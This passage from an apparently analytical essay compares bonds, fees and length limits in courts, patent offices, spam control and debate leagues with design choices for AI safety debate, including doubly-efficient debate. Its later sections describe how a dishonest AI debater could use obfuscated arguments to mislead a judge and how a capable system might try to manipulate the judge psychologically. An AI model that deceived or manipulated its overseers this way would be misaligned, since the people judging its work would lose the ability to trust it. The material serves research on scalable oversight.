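| 50% | 5% | 1*G* | 19*G* |
| 3% | 2% | about 32*G* | 49*G* |
| 1% | 2% | 99*G* | 49*G* |

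In the first case the judge misses half of all false arguments, but a wide range of bond sizes still works. A fee between 0.5*G* and 0.95*G* would also work, but honest authors would pay much more. Someone with a sound argument expects to keep 0.45*G* with the smallest effective fee and 0.9*G* with the smallest effective bond, because they lose the bond only one time in 20.

No bond works when the judge is more likely to reject a sound argument than a false one, because any bond large enough to deter false arguments would already have deterred the sound ones. This can happen when someone has polished a false argument until every step looks right, while the sound argument contains an unfamiliar step that makes the judge suspicious.

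The middle case resembles a judge spot-checking an obfuscated argument. Suppose a false argument has one false step in 1,000, and the judge checks ten steps at random and mistakes a correct step for a false one 0.2% of the time. The judge then condemns about 2% of sound arguments and 3% of false ones. A bond could work in principle, but it would have to be more than 30 times the gain, and a small error in estimating either rate could mean that no bond works. A bond can therefore make up for a judge who often misses errors only if that judge rarely condemns sound work.

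These calculations assume that false and sound arguments bring their authors the same gain. In the first case, some bond still works as long as the gain from a false argument is less than 19 times the gain from a sound one. In the second case, the bond fails if the gain from a false argument is only 1.5 times as large.

They also assume that people know whether their own arguments are sound. An author who believes a false argument will expect to get the bond back and submit anyway, which matters when people submit AI-written papers they can't check. But a bond may help with authors who have doubts. In the first case, an author who thinks there is an even chance their paper is sound has a 27.5% chance of losing the bond. If the bond is 3*G*, submitting loses money on average, but it becomes profitable if the author checks the paper first and finds it is sound. The bond therefore gives the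 author a reason to do some of the judge's checking.

A venue would also have to decide what counts as condemnation. Selective conferences reject most papers, including many that are correct but not very interesting. Keeping the bond after every rejection would punish these papers along with false ones. If a conference kept the bond only for faults that anyone can confirm, such as invented references, *f* would be very low, but the bond would not deter subtler errors.

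### What happened when courts became more expensive

Courts have charged people to bring arguments on a much larger scale than conferences have. Employment tribunals in Great Britain, which hear disputes between workers and employers, were free until July 2013. The government then introduced fees of £390 for a simple claim that went to a hearing, such as one for unpaid wages, and £1,200 for a more complex one, such as unfair dismissal. One of its aims was to deter claims without merit.

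Claims to UK employment tribunals fell by about two-thirds after the tribunals began charging fees, and stayed low. The UK Supreme Court ruled the fees unlawful in *UNISON* (2017) and noted that a smaller share of claims had succeeded since the fees began, and a larger share had failed. If the fees had mainly deterred bad claims, the reverse should have happened.

The tribunal could order a losing employer to repay the fee, so the fee worked rather like a bond. It sorted claims badly, partly because the chance of success a claimant needed depended on the size of the claim. Someone claiming £500 in wages, who would get the £390 fee back on winning, needed at least a 44% chance of success to break even. Someone claiming £10,000 for unfair dismissal needed only an 11% chance to justify risking the £1,200 fee. The fees therefore discouraged small claims with fairly good prospects more than large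 ones with poor prospects. The court observed that no sensible person would pay £390 to pursue £500 unless almost certain to win and to be paid in full.

The success rates are an imperfect test, because from 2014 workers also had to contact a conciliation service before making a claim. If employers settled the strongest cases at that stage, the remaining cases would have looked weaker at the tribunal even if the fees had deterred some bad claims.

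In 1996, Congress made it harder for prisoners to sue by passing the Prison Litigation Reform Act. Poor prisoners could previously bring a federal case without paying the filing fee, but the Act made them pay all of it in instalments from their prison accounts. Prisoners also had to use the prison's own complaints procedure before suing. After courts had dismissed three of a prisoner's cases as frivolous, malicious or legally inadequate, the prisoner had to pay the whole fee in advance for any new case, unless they were in imminent danger of serious injury.

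Margo Schlanger's *Inmate Litigation* (2003) found that federal filings by inmates fell by 43% between 1995 and 2001, although the number of people in prisons and jails rose by 23%. The success rate of the remaining cases did not rise and may have fallen. However, the Prison Litigation Reform Act also made cases harder to win, for example by letting courts dismiss valid claims if the prisoner had missed a step in the complaints procedure. This could have hidden an improvement in the quality of the claims.

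Most prisoners sue without a lawyer and may have little idea of their chances, so even a well-designed fee might not have deterred weak claims more than strong ones. An experienced researcher can probably judge a paper's chances better, but a newcomer with an AI-written paper may have about as little idea as the prisoners.

### Postage for email

In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (1992), Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed deterring junk email by requiring a sender's computer to solve a small puzzle for every message. The recipient could check the answer almost instantly, and the sender couldn't reuse it because the puzzle would depend on the message and its recipient. If each puzzle took ten seconds, one computer could send at most 8,640 messages a day. Someone who writes 20 emails a day would hardly notice the delay, but a spammer who wanted to send millions a day would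 need hundreds of machines.

In *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004), Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton used real email traffic to test whether making senders' computers solve a puzzle for each message would deter spam without blocking legitimate email. They estimated how hard the puzzles would have to be to make spam unprofitable, and how hard they would have to be if spammers used hijacked computers. At either level of difficulty, many legitimate senders could no longer have sent their usual amount of email. The puzzles would have failed to separate spammers from honest senders because some spammers could steal the computing power they needed, while honest bulk senders, such as mailing lists, would have had to pay for it.

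Thede Loder, Marshall Van Alstyne and Rick Wash proposed a bond instead in *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication* (2006). An unknown sender deposits money with each message, and the recipient decides after reading it whether to keep the deposit. Honest senders can expect their money back, so the deposit can be larger than a stamp. Loder and colleagues argue that a bond can work better than even a perfect spam filter, because senders may know things about a message's value that no filter could infer from its text.

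This arrangement also gives the recipient a reason to keep the deposits on useful messages. A friend or business partner who did this would soon stop receiving messages, but a journal that needs money and has thousands of authors might not suffer much from a few unfair decisions. The temptation would raise *f* in the notation above. A venue could reduce the temptation by giving forfeited bonds to someone with no say in the decision.

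### Curl stops paying for bugs

Changing the reward can work as well as charging a fee. In April 2019 the developers of curl, a free program for transferring data, started a bug bounty, which paid people who found security flaws in the program, according to *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). People whose reports were rejected lost only their time. Once AI could write a plausible report in moments, even a tiny chance of payment made a false report worth sending. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, said that fewer than 5% of reports were real in 2025, compared with more than 15% in earlier years.

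Stenberg first tried milder remedies, according to LWN, a news site for programmers. He asked people submitting reports to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough. These penalties all depended on a reputation that people could replace for free. A deposit doesn't have this weakness, because a new account would need a new deposit.

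Curl ended the bounty in January 2026. According to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, it planned to keep accepting reports from February, but without payment. Removing the payment reduces *G* for everyone. It should deter people who care only about the money, while those who use curl or want recognition for finding a flaw still have a reason to report one. But skilled researchers who make a living from bounties may look elsewhere, and curl would then lose some good reports too.

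A small bond might have kept more of them. Curl's developers can usually tell whether a reported flaw is real, though it takes them time. If they catch 99% of false reports and the reward is 1,000 dollars, a deposit of just over 10 dollars would make false reports lose money on average. People who trusted a chatbot's report might still send one or two, but losing their deposits would give them a reason to stop. The developers would still have to examine every report, and collecting deposits from people around the world would take work and money.

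### Ability to pay

A hundred dollars may be trivial to a company laboratory but a serious expense for a student, especially in a poor country. A charge high enough to stop rich authors from submitting weak papers can therefore also exclude poor authors whose papers are strong. Bonds can make this worse, because in the first case in the table an author with 5,000 dollars to gain would need to deposit at least that much. The expected loss for a sound paper is only 250 dollars, but few students could put up the full deposit or safely risk losing it.

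Waivers can help. Fourie found that 88 of the economics journals reported waivers for authors in low-income countries, and 18 offered a student rate. But waivers can miss people who need them. British employment tribunals reduced or waived fees for claimants with low incomes and few savings, yet the Supreme Court concluded that many people still couldn't afford to claim.

A waiver also removes the deterrent for everyone who qualifies, including people with bad papers. IJCAI bases its waiver on the number of papers, not income, so ten unconnected authors with one weak paper each pay nothing. This protects newcomers, but it means the fee doesn't limit growth in the number of authors who submit only once. The waiver also gives people who submit many papers a reason to put each one under a different name. IJCAI-ECAI 2026 required every author to register and to have an ORCID, a researcher identification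 number, which makes it somewhat harder to use invented authors but doesn't stop anyone from recruiting real people.

A venue could also take the bond in something other than money. ACL Rolling Review in effect does this, because contributors who don't finish their reviews can lose their own papers. An author with no money can offer this kind of bond, but only by finding someone qualified to review. A university or charity could also put up cash bonds for authors who can't afford them. It would then want to check the papers before risking its money, which would spare the venue's reviewers some work but leave authors without an institution at a disadvantage.

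## What happens when courts, patent offices and debate leagues limit the arguments in one dispute?

Submission caps, reviewing duties and fees mostly affect how many arguments reach a judge. Courts, patent offices and debating competitions also limit what people may say in a single dispute. These limits are closer to the transcript budget that designers of an AI debate must choose, meaning the total number of words, statements or rounds the judge will see.

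People often respond to such limits by increasing something the rule doesn't limit. Lawyers with a page limit fitted more words on each page, and debaters with a time limit learned to speak at more than twice the normal speed. Equal limits can also hurt one side more than the other. In US civil trials, plaintiffs have typically taken about twice as long as defendants to present their cases, so giving both sides equal time mainly shortens the plaintiff's case.

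### Word limits on written arguments

Until 1998, US federal appeals courts limited each side's main written argument, called a brief, to 50 pages. *A short history of the 1998 amendment to Rule 32* (Struve, 2014) describes how computers undermined this limit. Printing experts told the courts' rules committee that 50 pages from a 1970 office typewriter held about 12,500 words, while a computer could fit well over 14,000 without any tricks. Lawyers could fit in still more by choosing a compact typeface, tightening the spacing or moving text into footnotes. The committee concluded that the page limit had become "virtually meaningless" and favored whoever had the best typesetting.

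The committee spent six years looking for a better unit. It considered limiting characters per inch and words per page, and dropped a limit of 90,000 characters because some word processors counted spaces and others didn't. It settled on 14,000 words, which it treated as equal to the old 50 pages. That was 12% more than 50 typewritten pages would have held, so the new limit made some of the growth permanent.

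In December 2016 the courts cut the limit to 13,000 words for a main brief and 6,500 for a reply, according to a summary by the First Circuit appeals court. The law firm Shutts & Bowen reported that many judges had complained that briefs were too long, and that many lawyers were dismayed by the cut. With one main brief from each side and one reply, judges now have at most 32,500 words to read, which takes a little over two hours at 250 words a minute.

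Judges can allow longer briefs. According to the official notes to the *Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure*, they are expected to do so in complex cases, such as when a party has to answer several opponents. Outsiders may also file briefs supporting one side, usually with the court's permission or everyone's consent. Each can be up to half as long as a main brief, and the rules don't limit how many can be filed. A party could therefore get round its own word limit by writing briefs for its allies to file. To discourage this, the rules require outsiders to disclose whether a party's lawyer wrote any of the brief or a party helped pay for it.

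Word limits are harder to evade than page limits, but one patent owner tried. *Pi-Net International, Inc. v. JPMorgan Chase & Co* (Federal Circuit, 2015) describes how Pi-Net deleted the spaces in legal citations, so that a citation of 14 words counted as one. Pi-Net then offered a corrected brief that replaced citations and phrases with codes such as "TOA1", which the judges would have had to look up elsewhere in the brief. The court found some of the codes nearly incomprehensible and dismissed the appeal, as the ABA Journal's *Squished-together words don't count as one, Federal Circuit says; appeal is tossed* reports. Both tricks lowered the word count but made the brief slower to read, so a word limit protects a judge's attention only if the writing stays readable.

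The effect of shorter briefs on the quality of decisions is less clear. Sisk and Heise (2015), in *"Too Many Notes"?*, studied a random sample of civil appeals that one federal court decided between 2010 and 2013. The side that appealed was more likely to win if its brief was longer, although judges often warn that a long brief suggests a weak case. This held after Sisk and Heise controlled for the type of issue, the parties and the stage of the case. Samaha, Heise and Sisk (2020), in *Inputs and Outputs on Appeal*, later studied three appeals courts and found no evidence that short briefs were more persuasive.

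These studies don't show that adding words wins appeals. Sisk and Heise suggest that complex cases may both lead to longer briefs and be more likely to involve a mistake by the lower court. If so, a tighter limit would mainly affect the appeals that most deserve a long explanation, and weak appeals that need few words would still fit within it.

### Fixed hours at trial

Some judges also limit how long each side may take to present its evidence at trial. Engstrom (2018), in *The Trouble with Trial Time Limits*, traces the practice to a 1977 lawsuit against Xerox. After about four months, the transcript was 12,322 pages long and the plaintiff had called only two of its more than 30 main witnesses. The judge gave the plaintiff six months to present its evidence, 50% longer than its lawyers' highest estimate, and offered to extend the limit if it caused unforeseen hardship. The plaintiff finished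 at the end of the last day.

Limits have since spread to ordinary cases and become much tighter. Engstrom describes a complex case in which 16 defendants shared 8.5 hours, and another in which a defendant had 21 minutes. A California judge who had allowed two days for a divorce trial ended it at 4:29 on the second afternoon, in the middle of a lawyer's question.

Judges give several reasons for these limits. Shorter trials are easier on jurors and allow more people to serve. Federal researchers found that jurors in trials of more than 20 days were more likely to be retired or unemployed than the general population, and less likely to have a college education. A total time limit also lets the lawyers, who know the case best, decide what to leave out, so the judge doesn't have to rule on whether each witness is worth hearing. Many judges also think limits make lawyers present their cases more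 clearly.

Engstrom doubts that the limits save as much time as judges hope. Lawyers may treat the limit as a target and use all of it. To set a sensible limit, a judge must first study the witness lists and the likely evidence, which takes time. Lawyers must also do extra work to shorten a case. Engstrom cites a RAND study of a related practice, in which judges managed cases closely before trial. The cases ended sooner, but lawyers spent more hours on them.

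A rushed presentation can also make the decision harder. In one insurance trial that Engstrom describes, each side had nine hours. The plaintiff's lawyer hurried through the explanation of how insurance works, and most of the jurors got lost. The jury deliberated for 16 hours, nearly as long as it had spent hearing evidence, and still could not agree.

Other judges have had better experiences. In the Civil Jury Project's *Time Limits in Civil Jury Trials*, Judge Gorton, who routinely uses limits, reports never having had to cut a lawyer off while questioning a witness, and finds that lawyers adapt once they know the rules. These accounts are compatible, since generous limits may work well where severe ones fail. But nobody seems to have compared similar trials with and without a limit.

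The court also has to decide which side's limit the time counts against, and each way of deciding lets lawyers or witnesses waste the other side's time.

| Who loses the time | What this encourages |
|---|---|
| The side that called the witness, even while the opponent asks questions | Long questioning by the opponent |
| The side asking questions, even during objections | Frequent, lengthy objections |
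| Whichever side is asking questions or objecting | Slow answers from the opponent's witnesses |
| As above, but the side that loses an objection pays for the argument about it | Disputes over who lost |

Slow answers are hard to prevent. One lawyer told Engstrom that the other side's witnesses had used up the final hours by asking for water, for questions to be repeated and to see documents again. The lawyer had 73 minutes left to question seven witnesses. The time limit gave the witnesses a reason to stall, because every minute they wasted left the lawyer less time to challenge their evidence.

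### Choosing a few patent claims

A patent ends with numbered claims, each of which defines something that other people may not make or use without permission. A patent owner can win a lawsuit if the defendant has infringed just one valid claim, so the defendant has to defeat every claim the owner brings. This gives owners a reason to bring many claims.

The Federal Circuit's *In Re Katz Interactive Processing Patent Litigation* (2011) concerned 25 lawsuits that Ronald Katz's company had filed over automated telephone systems, with 1,975 claims from 31 patents against 165 defendants. The trial court told the company to choose up to 40 claims against each group of related defendants, then cut these to 16 after the two sides had exchanged evidence. The company could use no more than 64 claims in total, about 3% of the original number.

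The trial court allowed an exception for any additional claim that raised a new issue. Katz's company never tried to show that a particular claim did so. It argued instead that the limit was too low and asked the court to set the unused claims aside for later lawsuits. The court refused, but it let the company add some closely related claims, which brought the total to almost 100.

The Federal Circuit approved this procedure. It reasoned that it was fair to make the company identify which of its claims were different, because the company was in the best position to do so. According to the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, courts have also justified such limits by citing the difficulty for jurors and the strain on court resources.

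Patent owners also have good reason to choose their strongest claims, because if they lose on those, they may lose the others too. The Federal Circuit accepted that its judgment might prevent Katz's company from suing over the claims it had left out. The law firm Finnegan (2016) describes a later case in which the software company Nuance took only some of its patents to trial and lost, and the judgment covered the rest. An author who withdraws a paper to meet a conference's cap can submit it elsewhere, so a bad choice does the author much less harm.

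The limit worked in Katz's case partly because so many of the claims overlapped. They came from only eight descriptions of inventions. If 500 of the claims had raised new issues, the exception would have allowed them all, provided the company had explained each one and the court had found time to check the explanations. A rule like this protects judges well against repetition, but much less well against many different arguments.

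### Fees for extra claims

The US Patent and Trademark Office tries to limit claims earlier, when an inventor applies for a patent. An application can contain 20 claims at no extra charge, and three of them can be independent, meaning they don't refer to another claim. Since January 2025, the standard fee has been $200 for each claim beyond the twentieth and $600 for each independent claim beyond the third, according to Honigman's *USPTO Fee Changes to Take Effect in January 2025*. The old fees were $100 and $480. An application with 25 claims, five of them independent, now costs an extra $2,200, up from $1,460.

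The US patent office wants to discourage excessive claims, but JD Supra's *USPTO Announces New Fee Schedule for 2025* notes that many applicants may already stop at three independent claims and 20 in total, the most they can file without paying extra. If so, the fee increase would make little difference to most applications. The existing fees would already be affecting behaviour, though applicants may also treat the free allowance as a normal length and fill it. Someone with a valuable drug or a widely used technology can easily pay for more claims, whatever their quality.

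Applicants can also file further applications based on the same invention, each with its own free allowance. Katz, for example, obtained many patents from a few descriptions. In 2025 the office began charging an extra $2,700 for follow-on applications filed more than six years after the original, and $4,000 for those filed after nine years, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper (2024). Applicants can still file follow-on applications in the first six years without the surcharge. The office also began charging applicants who list more than 50 earlier documents for the examiner to consider.

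The office had tried a stricter limit in 2007. Its rule would have allowed five independent claims and 25 in total, unless the applicant searched for similar earlier inventions and explained why the independent claims were new. The same package restricted follow-on applications, so the office evidently foresaw that applicants might use them to get round the limit. Applicants sued, and a judge blocked the rules the day before they were due to take effect. The office withdrew them in 2009, so nobody found out how well they would have worked.

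Unlike a fee, the 2007 exception would have required applicants who wanted extra claims to do work that helped the examiner. A rich applicant could have hired people to do that work, but the examiner would still have benefited.

Extra claims also make a patent more expensive to challenge later. Honigman gives the fee for requesting one common type of review as $23,750 for up to 20 claims, plus $470 for each further claim. An inventor who adds 20 claims to a standard application pays $4,000, but a competitor who wants to challenge all 40 pays an extra $9,400, and legal work adds to the difference. Challengers can save money by attacking only the claims that threaten them.

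### Speaking faster

In American policy debate, two teams of two students argue for and against a government policy. Each student gives a speech and later a shorter rebuttal. Both have fixed time limits, usually eight and five minutes in high schools. Judges generally treat an unanswered argument as conceded, which rewards teams for making as many arguments as they can.

The result is "spreading", a blend of "speed" and "reading". *Easy Listening* (2012) describes successful debaters who speak at up to 400 words a minute, and a former debater interviewed for the USC Digital Folklore Archives gives a range of 300 to 400. Ordinary conversation runs at about 150, half the lower figure. At 400 words a minute, a debater gets through 3,200 words in eight minutes, compared with 1,200 at normal speed. These speeds are estimates rather than measurements.

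Most listeners can follow recorded speech without much loss up to about 275 words a minute. Debaters partly make up for speaking faster than this by sending their evidence to everyone in the room to read along, since, as the former debater explains, people read faster than they can listen. Debaters have therefore got round the time limit first by speaking faster and then by using documents. The judge spends the same amount of time on the debate but has to work much harder during it.

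It isn't clear that faster debaters win more often. But a slow team may not be able to answer everything a fast team says, so even students who dislike spreading have a reason to learn it. Some judges penalize speed and others reward it, so debaters adapt to whoever is judging.

Educators have mostly responded by promoting slower types of debate rather than setting a maximum speed. One of these, Lincoln-Douglas debate, pits one student against another, usually on a question of values. Its debaters began speaking faster too, for the same reason. A new format doesn't solve the problem for long if judges still count unanswered arguments as conceded. *Easy Listening* notes that some other styles, such as the one used at world championships, put more weight on reasoning the public can follow.

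Designers of AI debates can avoid part of this problem by limiting words, which a computer can easily count in a written transcript. Debaters then gain nothing by going faster, but they could still write dense sentences that take longer to understand, as Pi-Net's lawyers did with their codes.

### When equal limits favour one side

US judges often give plaintiffs and defendants equal trial time, assuming this is fair. Engstrom argues that it usually favours defendants. In an injury case, the plaintiff must prove that the defendant was at fault, that this caused the injury, and how much harm the injury did. The defendant can win by disproving any one of these, and the plaintiff may not know in advance which one the defence will attack.

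Engstrom supports this argument with data that the National Center for State Courts collected in 1985, before time limits were common. The table gives the median time each side used in jury trials.

| Type of case | Plaintiff | Defendant | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor accident | 5 h 36 min | 2 h 13 min | 2.5 |
| Other injury or damage | 5 h 45 min | 2 h 10 min | 2.7 |
| Contract | 7 h 2 min | 3 h 52 min | 1.8 |
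| Professional malpractice | 8 h 20 min | 5 h 26 min | 1.5 |
| Product liability | 16 h 4 min | 5 h 38 min | 2.9 |
| Other civil | 8 h 18 min | 3 h 42 min | 2.2 |

A limit of six hours per side in a typical product liability trial would cut ten hours from the plaintiff's case and none from the defendant's. The true difference between the sides may be smaller, because the figures don't list the defence's cross-examination of the plaintiff's witnesses separately and probably include it in the plaintiff's hours. An equal limit is hardest on plaintiffs when the court also counts this cross-examination against the plaintiff's time.

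Patent cases show that the accuser can also be the side that benefits from a large number of claims. If a patent owner brings 100 claims and each side has ten hours, the defendant has six minutes to defeat each claim. The owner needs only one to survive, and can spend most of the ten hours on the best few. Limiting the owner to five claims gives the defendant two hours for each. Here the limit corrects an imbalance that equal time would leave in place.

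The same arithmetic explains why spreading is tempting. Suppose an argument takes 15 seconds to state and 45 seconds to answer. In eight minutes each, one team can make 32 arguments and the other can answer ten. If both teams double their speed, the first makes 64 and the second answers 21, so the number of unanswered arguments roughly doubles, from 22 to 43. Shorter speeches would reduce that number, but the second team could still answer only a third of the arguments. To close the gap, the organisers would have to limit the number of arguments as well as the time, stop treating unanswered arguments as conceded, or adopt Irving and colleagues' rule that exposing one bad argument can be enough to win.

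The order of the speeches matters too, because two sides with equal total time can still have unequal time at the point where it matters most, leaving one with far too little to reply. Each team in a high school policy debate speaks for 26 minutes, but halfway through, the team opposing the policy gives an eight-minute speech and a five-minute rebuttal in a row. One speaker from the other team then has five minutes to answer both.

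Appeals courts give more space to the party that brings the appeal. That party can write a main brief and a reply, 19,500 words in all, while the other party gets 13,000. The courts can set this difference in advance because they know who is trying to overturn the earlier decision. This would be harder in a dispute where the judge doesn't know which side needs more room, because both sides could say that they do.

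## What do limits on number and length do to an AI debate in theory?

In theory, a judge can settle an enormous dispute by reading a few dozen statements, as long as the debaters know which parts of it to focus on. Limiting the number of statements keeps debaters from flooding the judge and may exclude surprisingly few arguments. But it does little to help an honest debater who can't find the flaw in the other side's case. Since 2023, researchers have tackled that problem by restricting the arguments themselves. Some protocols require debaters to write out every step, while others require a case that would still hold despite a few mistakes.

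### One path through the argument

The main claim of an argument usually rests on several sub-claims, each of which rests on several more, and so on down to claims simple enough for the judge to check directly. Computer scientists draw this structure as an upside-down tree and call the claims at the bottom its leaves.

A written report has to cover the whole tree of sub-claims, whereas a debate follows one path from the top to a single leaf. At each level the opponent picks one sub-claim to dispute, and the debaters ignore the rest. Irving and colleagues compare the judge to an amateur watching two professionals play Go. The best opening move depends on every way the game could continue. The amateur sees only one continuation but can count the score at the end, and the result is good evidence about the opening move because both players made the strongest moves they could find.

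For this to work, debaters must stick to one line of argument. In the holiday example, suppose Alice proposes Alaska, Bob counters with Bali, and Alice switches to Hawaii. Irving and colleagues say Alice should then lose, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. The rule would be harsh in a conversation between friends, but without it a debate could split into many branches and the judge would have to follow them all.

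Debaters can turn a calculation with a million steps into a tree, even though it doesn't seem to branch. One debater states the result at the halfway point, the other says which half contains a mistake, and they repeat the process on that half. After 20 rounds they are arguing about a single step.

### What extra rounds can settle

Irving and colleagues use complexity theory to work out what debates of different lengths could achieve. Complexity theory classifies problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. They replace the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube.

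Without debaters, the judge can answer only questions it can work out for itself. One statement from one debater lets it check a proposed solution, such as a completed Sudoku. A second statement, from an opponent, lets it answer questions of the form "Is there a proposal to which nobody has a good objection?", and each further statement adds a reply to the last one. The problems that a given number of statements can settle make up one level of the polynomial hierarchy. Chess puzzles have the same structure. White can force mate in two moves if it has a first move that lets it give mate on its second, whatever Black replies.

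If the number of rounds can grow with the size of the question, perfect debaters can settle any problem in PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the calculation takes. One example is working out who would win a board game if both sides played perfectly, on a board of any size and with a generous limit on the number of turns.

Complexity theorists generally believe that PSPACE is much larger than any level of the polynomial hierarchy. A flat limit of six statements for every debate would therefore greatly reduce the range of questions that debate can settle in theory, while a limit that rises with the size of the question might reduce it very little.

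Irving and colleagues use the example of counting the primes below a trillion to show how few rounds a debate about a huge question can need. Alice states the total and the number in the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then divides that half in the same way. After about 40 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge, who has only had to add and subtract until then, checks whether it is prime.

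However, in every round Bob must know which half is wrong, which could mean counting billions of primes. The PSPACE result assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues present it as an analogy for what real systems might do. They add that a judge who could follow only three statements at a time could still, in theory, decide a 100-statement debate by checking each step on its own. They suspect that real people working this way would make more mistakes.

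### How little the judge can read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of a debate the judge has to read, which the PSPACE result leaves open. Its measure, "debate query complexity", is the smallest number of bits (ones and zeros) a judge can read, in the debate and the original question together, and still be sure of reaching the right answer whatever a dishonest debater does.

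Their main technique is a kind of cross-examination. Suppose the answer depends on a calculation with a million simple operations, each of which turns two bits into one. Alice writes down the result of every operation. Bob either accepts them all or names one that is wrong. Naming one item in a million takes 20 bits. The judge reads those 20, then looks up Alice's result for that operation and its two input bits. So the judge reads 23 bits, although Alice has written a million.

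Bob can point to any mistake Alice has made, but he loses if the operation he points to is correct. The judge therefore needs to check only that operation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every problem in PSPACE (and a slightly larger class), the amount the judge must read grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the question's length, so squaring the length doubles the reading.

They conclude that a judge would need to read about 20 bits to settle a question a million bits long, however hard it was. This is a little optimistic, because 20 is the minimum when every bit of the question matters, and harder questions can need more. By their formula, a calculation with a trillion operations might need 43 bits, which is still very few.

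With cross-examination, the debaters write much more so that the judge has much less to read. A transcript budget that capped everything the debaters write would therefore rule the method out, but one that capped only what the judge reads would not.

A human judge would need to read more than 23 bits, since people need some context to understand a disputed line. Brown-Cohen and colleagues again assume debaters with unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows where the mistake is. They leave open whether the judge would still have so little to read when the debaters are real systems with limited computing power.

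### Fewer sub-claims or fewer rounds?

In a debate between ordinary systems, a designer can limit each debater to *k* sub-claims per turn and the debate to *d* rounds. The judge then reads about *k* × *d* statements, while the full argument tree can have *k*^*d* leaves.

| Sub-claims per turn (*k*) | Rounds (*d*) | Statements read | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 40 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 625 |
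| 10 | 2 | 20 | 100 |
| 20 | 2 | 40 | 400 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 1,048,576 |

In a debate with four rounds and ten sub-claims per round, the judge reads 40 statements, and halving either number halves that reading. But halving the sub-claims still allows an argument with 625 leaves, while halving the rounds allows only 100. The same 40 statements can cover 400 leaves if they are split into two rounds of 20 sub-claims, or more than a million if they are split into 20 rounds of two. A designer who wants to save reading without losing long arguments should therefore cut the sub-claims first. This works only up to a point, because many claims don't divide naturally into two, and every extra round is another chance for an honest debater to pick the wrong branch.

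A tighter cap leaves less room to hide a flaw. If one leaf is false and the opponent has to guess which, the chance of guessing right is 1 in 10,000 in the first debate, 1 in 625 in the second and 1 in 100 in the third. But a tighter cap also excludes any sound argument that needs more room. An argument with 5,000 steps fits in the first debate but not the other two. The debater could squeeze several steps into each statement, as Pi-Net's lawyers did with their codes, but then the judge might not be able to check the leaf at the end.

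Irving and colleagues suggest that a debater should be able to win by arguing that a question would take too long to settle within the limit. Suppose two systems, Alice and Bob, have 100 moves to debate who would win a game. Alice says 100 isn't enough, then plays to prolong the game while Bob plays to win quickly. If Bob wins within 100 moves, the limit was long enough. This rule lets an honest debater with a long argument say that it won't fit instead of oversimplifying it, but judges who accept that claim too readily will end up with no answers.

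They also suggest asking the judge's opinion after every statement to find out whether a limit is too short. If the last few statements still change the judge's mind, the debate ended too early. They want individual statements to be short because a very capable system might try to manipulate the judge psychologically. They think it could hardly do so in one short sentence, so the opponent would have time to point out the attempt.

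### The refuter's work grows faster

Any of these caps stops flooding. A debater limited to ten sub-claims per turn can't overload the judge, and a judge with time for 40 statements will read them all. But an obfuscated argument can mislead the judge without overloading them. Suppose the opponent picks a sound sub-claim in the first round instead of the flawed one, and everything below it is true. The judge then reads 40 correct statements and believes the false conclusion.

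The scarce resource in that debate is the refuter's effort, which grows much faster than the judge's reading. Suppose an AI refuter can check one leaf per second. With ten sub-claims per turn and four rounds, it can check all 10,000 leaves in under three hours and find any false one. With 12 rounds, the judge has 120 statements to read, which is still manageable in an evening, but the refuter could need more than 30,000 years to check the argument's trillion possible leaves.

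A cap can therefore defeat obfuscation if it is tight enough for the refuter to check everything, but a cap that tight also prevents debates about the larger questions people want AI to help with. With a looser cap, the refuter has to know roughly where a flaw is, and a dishonest debater can divide the argument so that nobody can tell.

In the RSA-2048 example, the dishonest debater could divide the possible factors into several ranges per turn, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe. With ten ranges, narrowing a 617-digit number down to a single candidate would take about 600 rounds. Reading the roughly 6,000 short statements would be tedious but possible for the judge. The opponent, however, would still have to factor the number to choose the right range each time.

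### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduced the first protocol to limit the refuter's work. It is "doubly efficient" because the honest debater needs only polynomial time, slightly more than it would take to solve the problem alone, and the judge needs far less. The dishonest debater loses even with unlimited computing power.

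In the simplest version, everyone agrees on a set of instructions for answering the question, some of which call for human judgement. The debate then takes three steps:

1. Alice carries out the instructions and writes down every step.
2. Bob checks the steps and names one that is wrong, if there is one.
3. The judge checks that step and decides who wins.

The number of human judgements stays constant, however long the calculation is. A lawyer, for example, could assess an AI-written contract by reading a few disputed sentences. Bob can find a mistake without special insight, because every step is written out and he can predict how a person would judge it.

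Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a version for judgements on which people may disagree. For each step, Alice estimates the probability that a person would say yes. The two debaters then jointly draw a random number, so that neither can rig the result, and use it with Alice's estimate to choose the answer for that step. If Bob thinks an estimate is wrong, he stops the debate, and the judge asks a sample of people about that one step.

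Suppose Alice is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out one study as badly flawed. Alice estimates that three-quarters of people would agree. Bob objects, and human raters look at the study. Alice wins if about three-quarters of them agree that it is badly flawed, and Bob wins if the share is very different.

Small errors in many estimates could add up to a wrong conclusion, so this version requires the instructions to be fairly insensitive to such errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number *K*. If the probability of every human answer changed by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer would change by less than *K* points. The number of human judgements grows with *K*², so for a million-step argument, *K* must be far below 1,000 for the method to save any human judgements.

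A constant number of human judgements can also be large. With *K* equal to 1, the published formula gives about 20 million judgements of the disputed step. That number comes from a proof, and a practical version would have to use far fewer.

The bigger limitation is that Alice must write out an argument that a person could check in full, given enough time. A programmer defending a large software change would have to document why every piece works, even the pieces nobody doubts. Powerful AI systems may also reach correct conclusions for which no such argument exists. Doubly-efficient debate saves the judge's attention by making the debaters write more, and it gives up the short exchange that made debate attractive.

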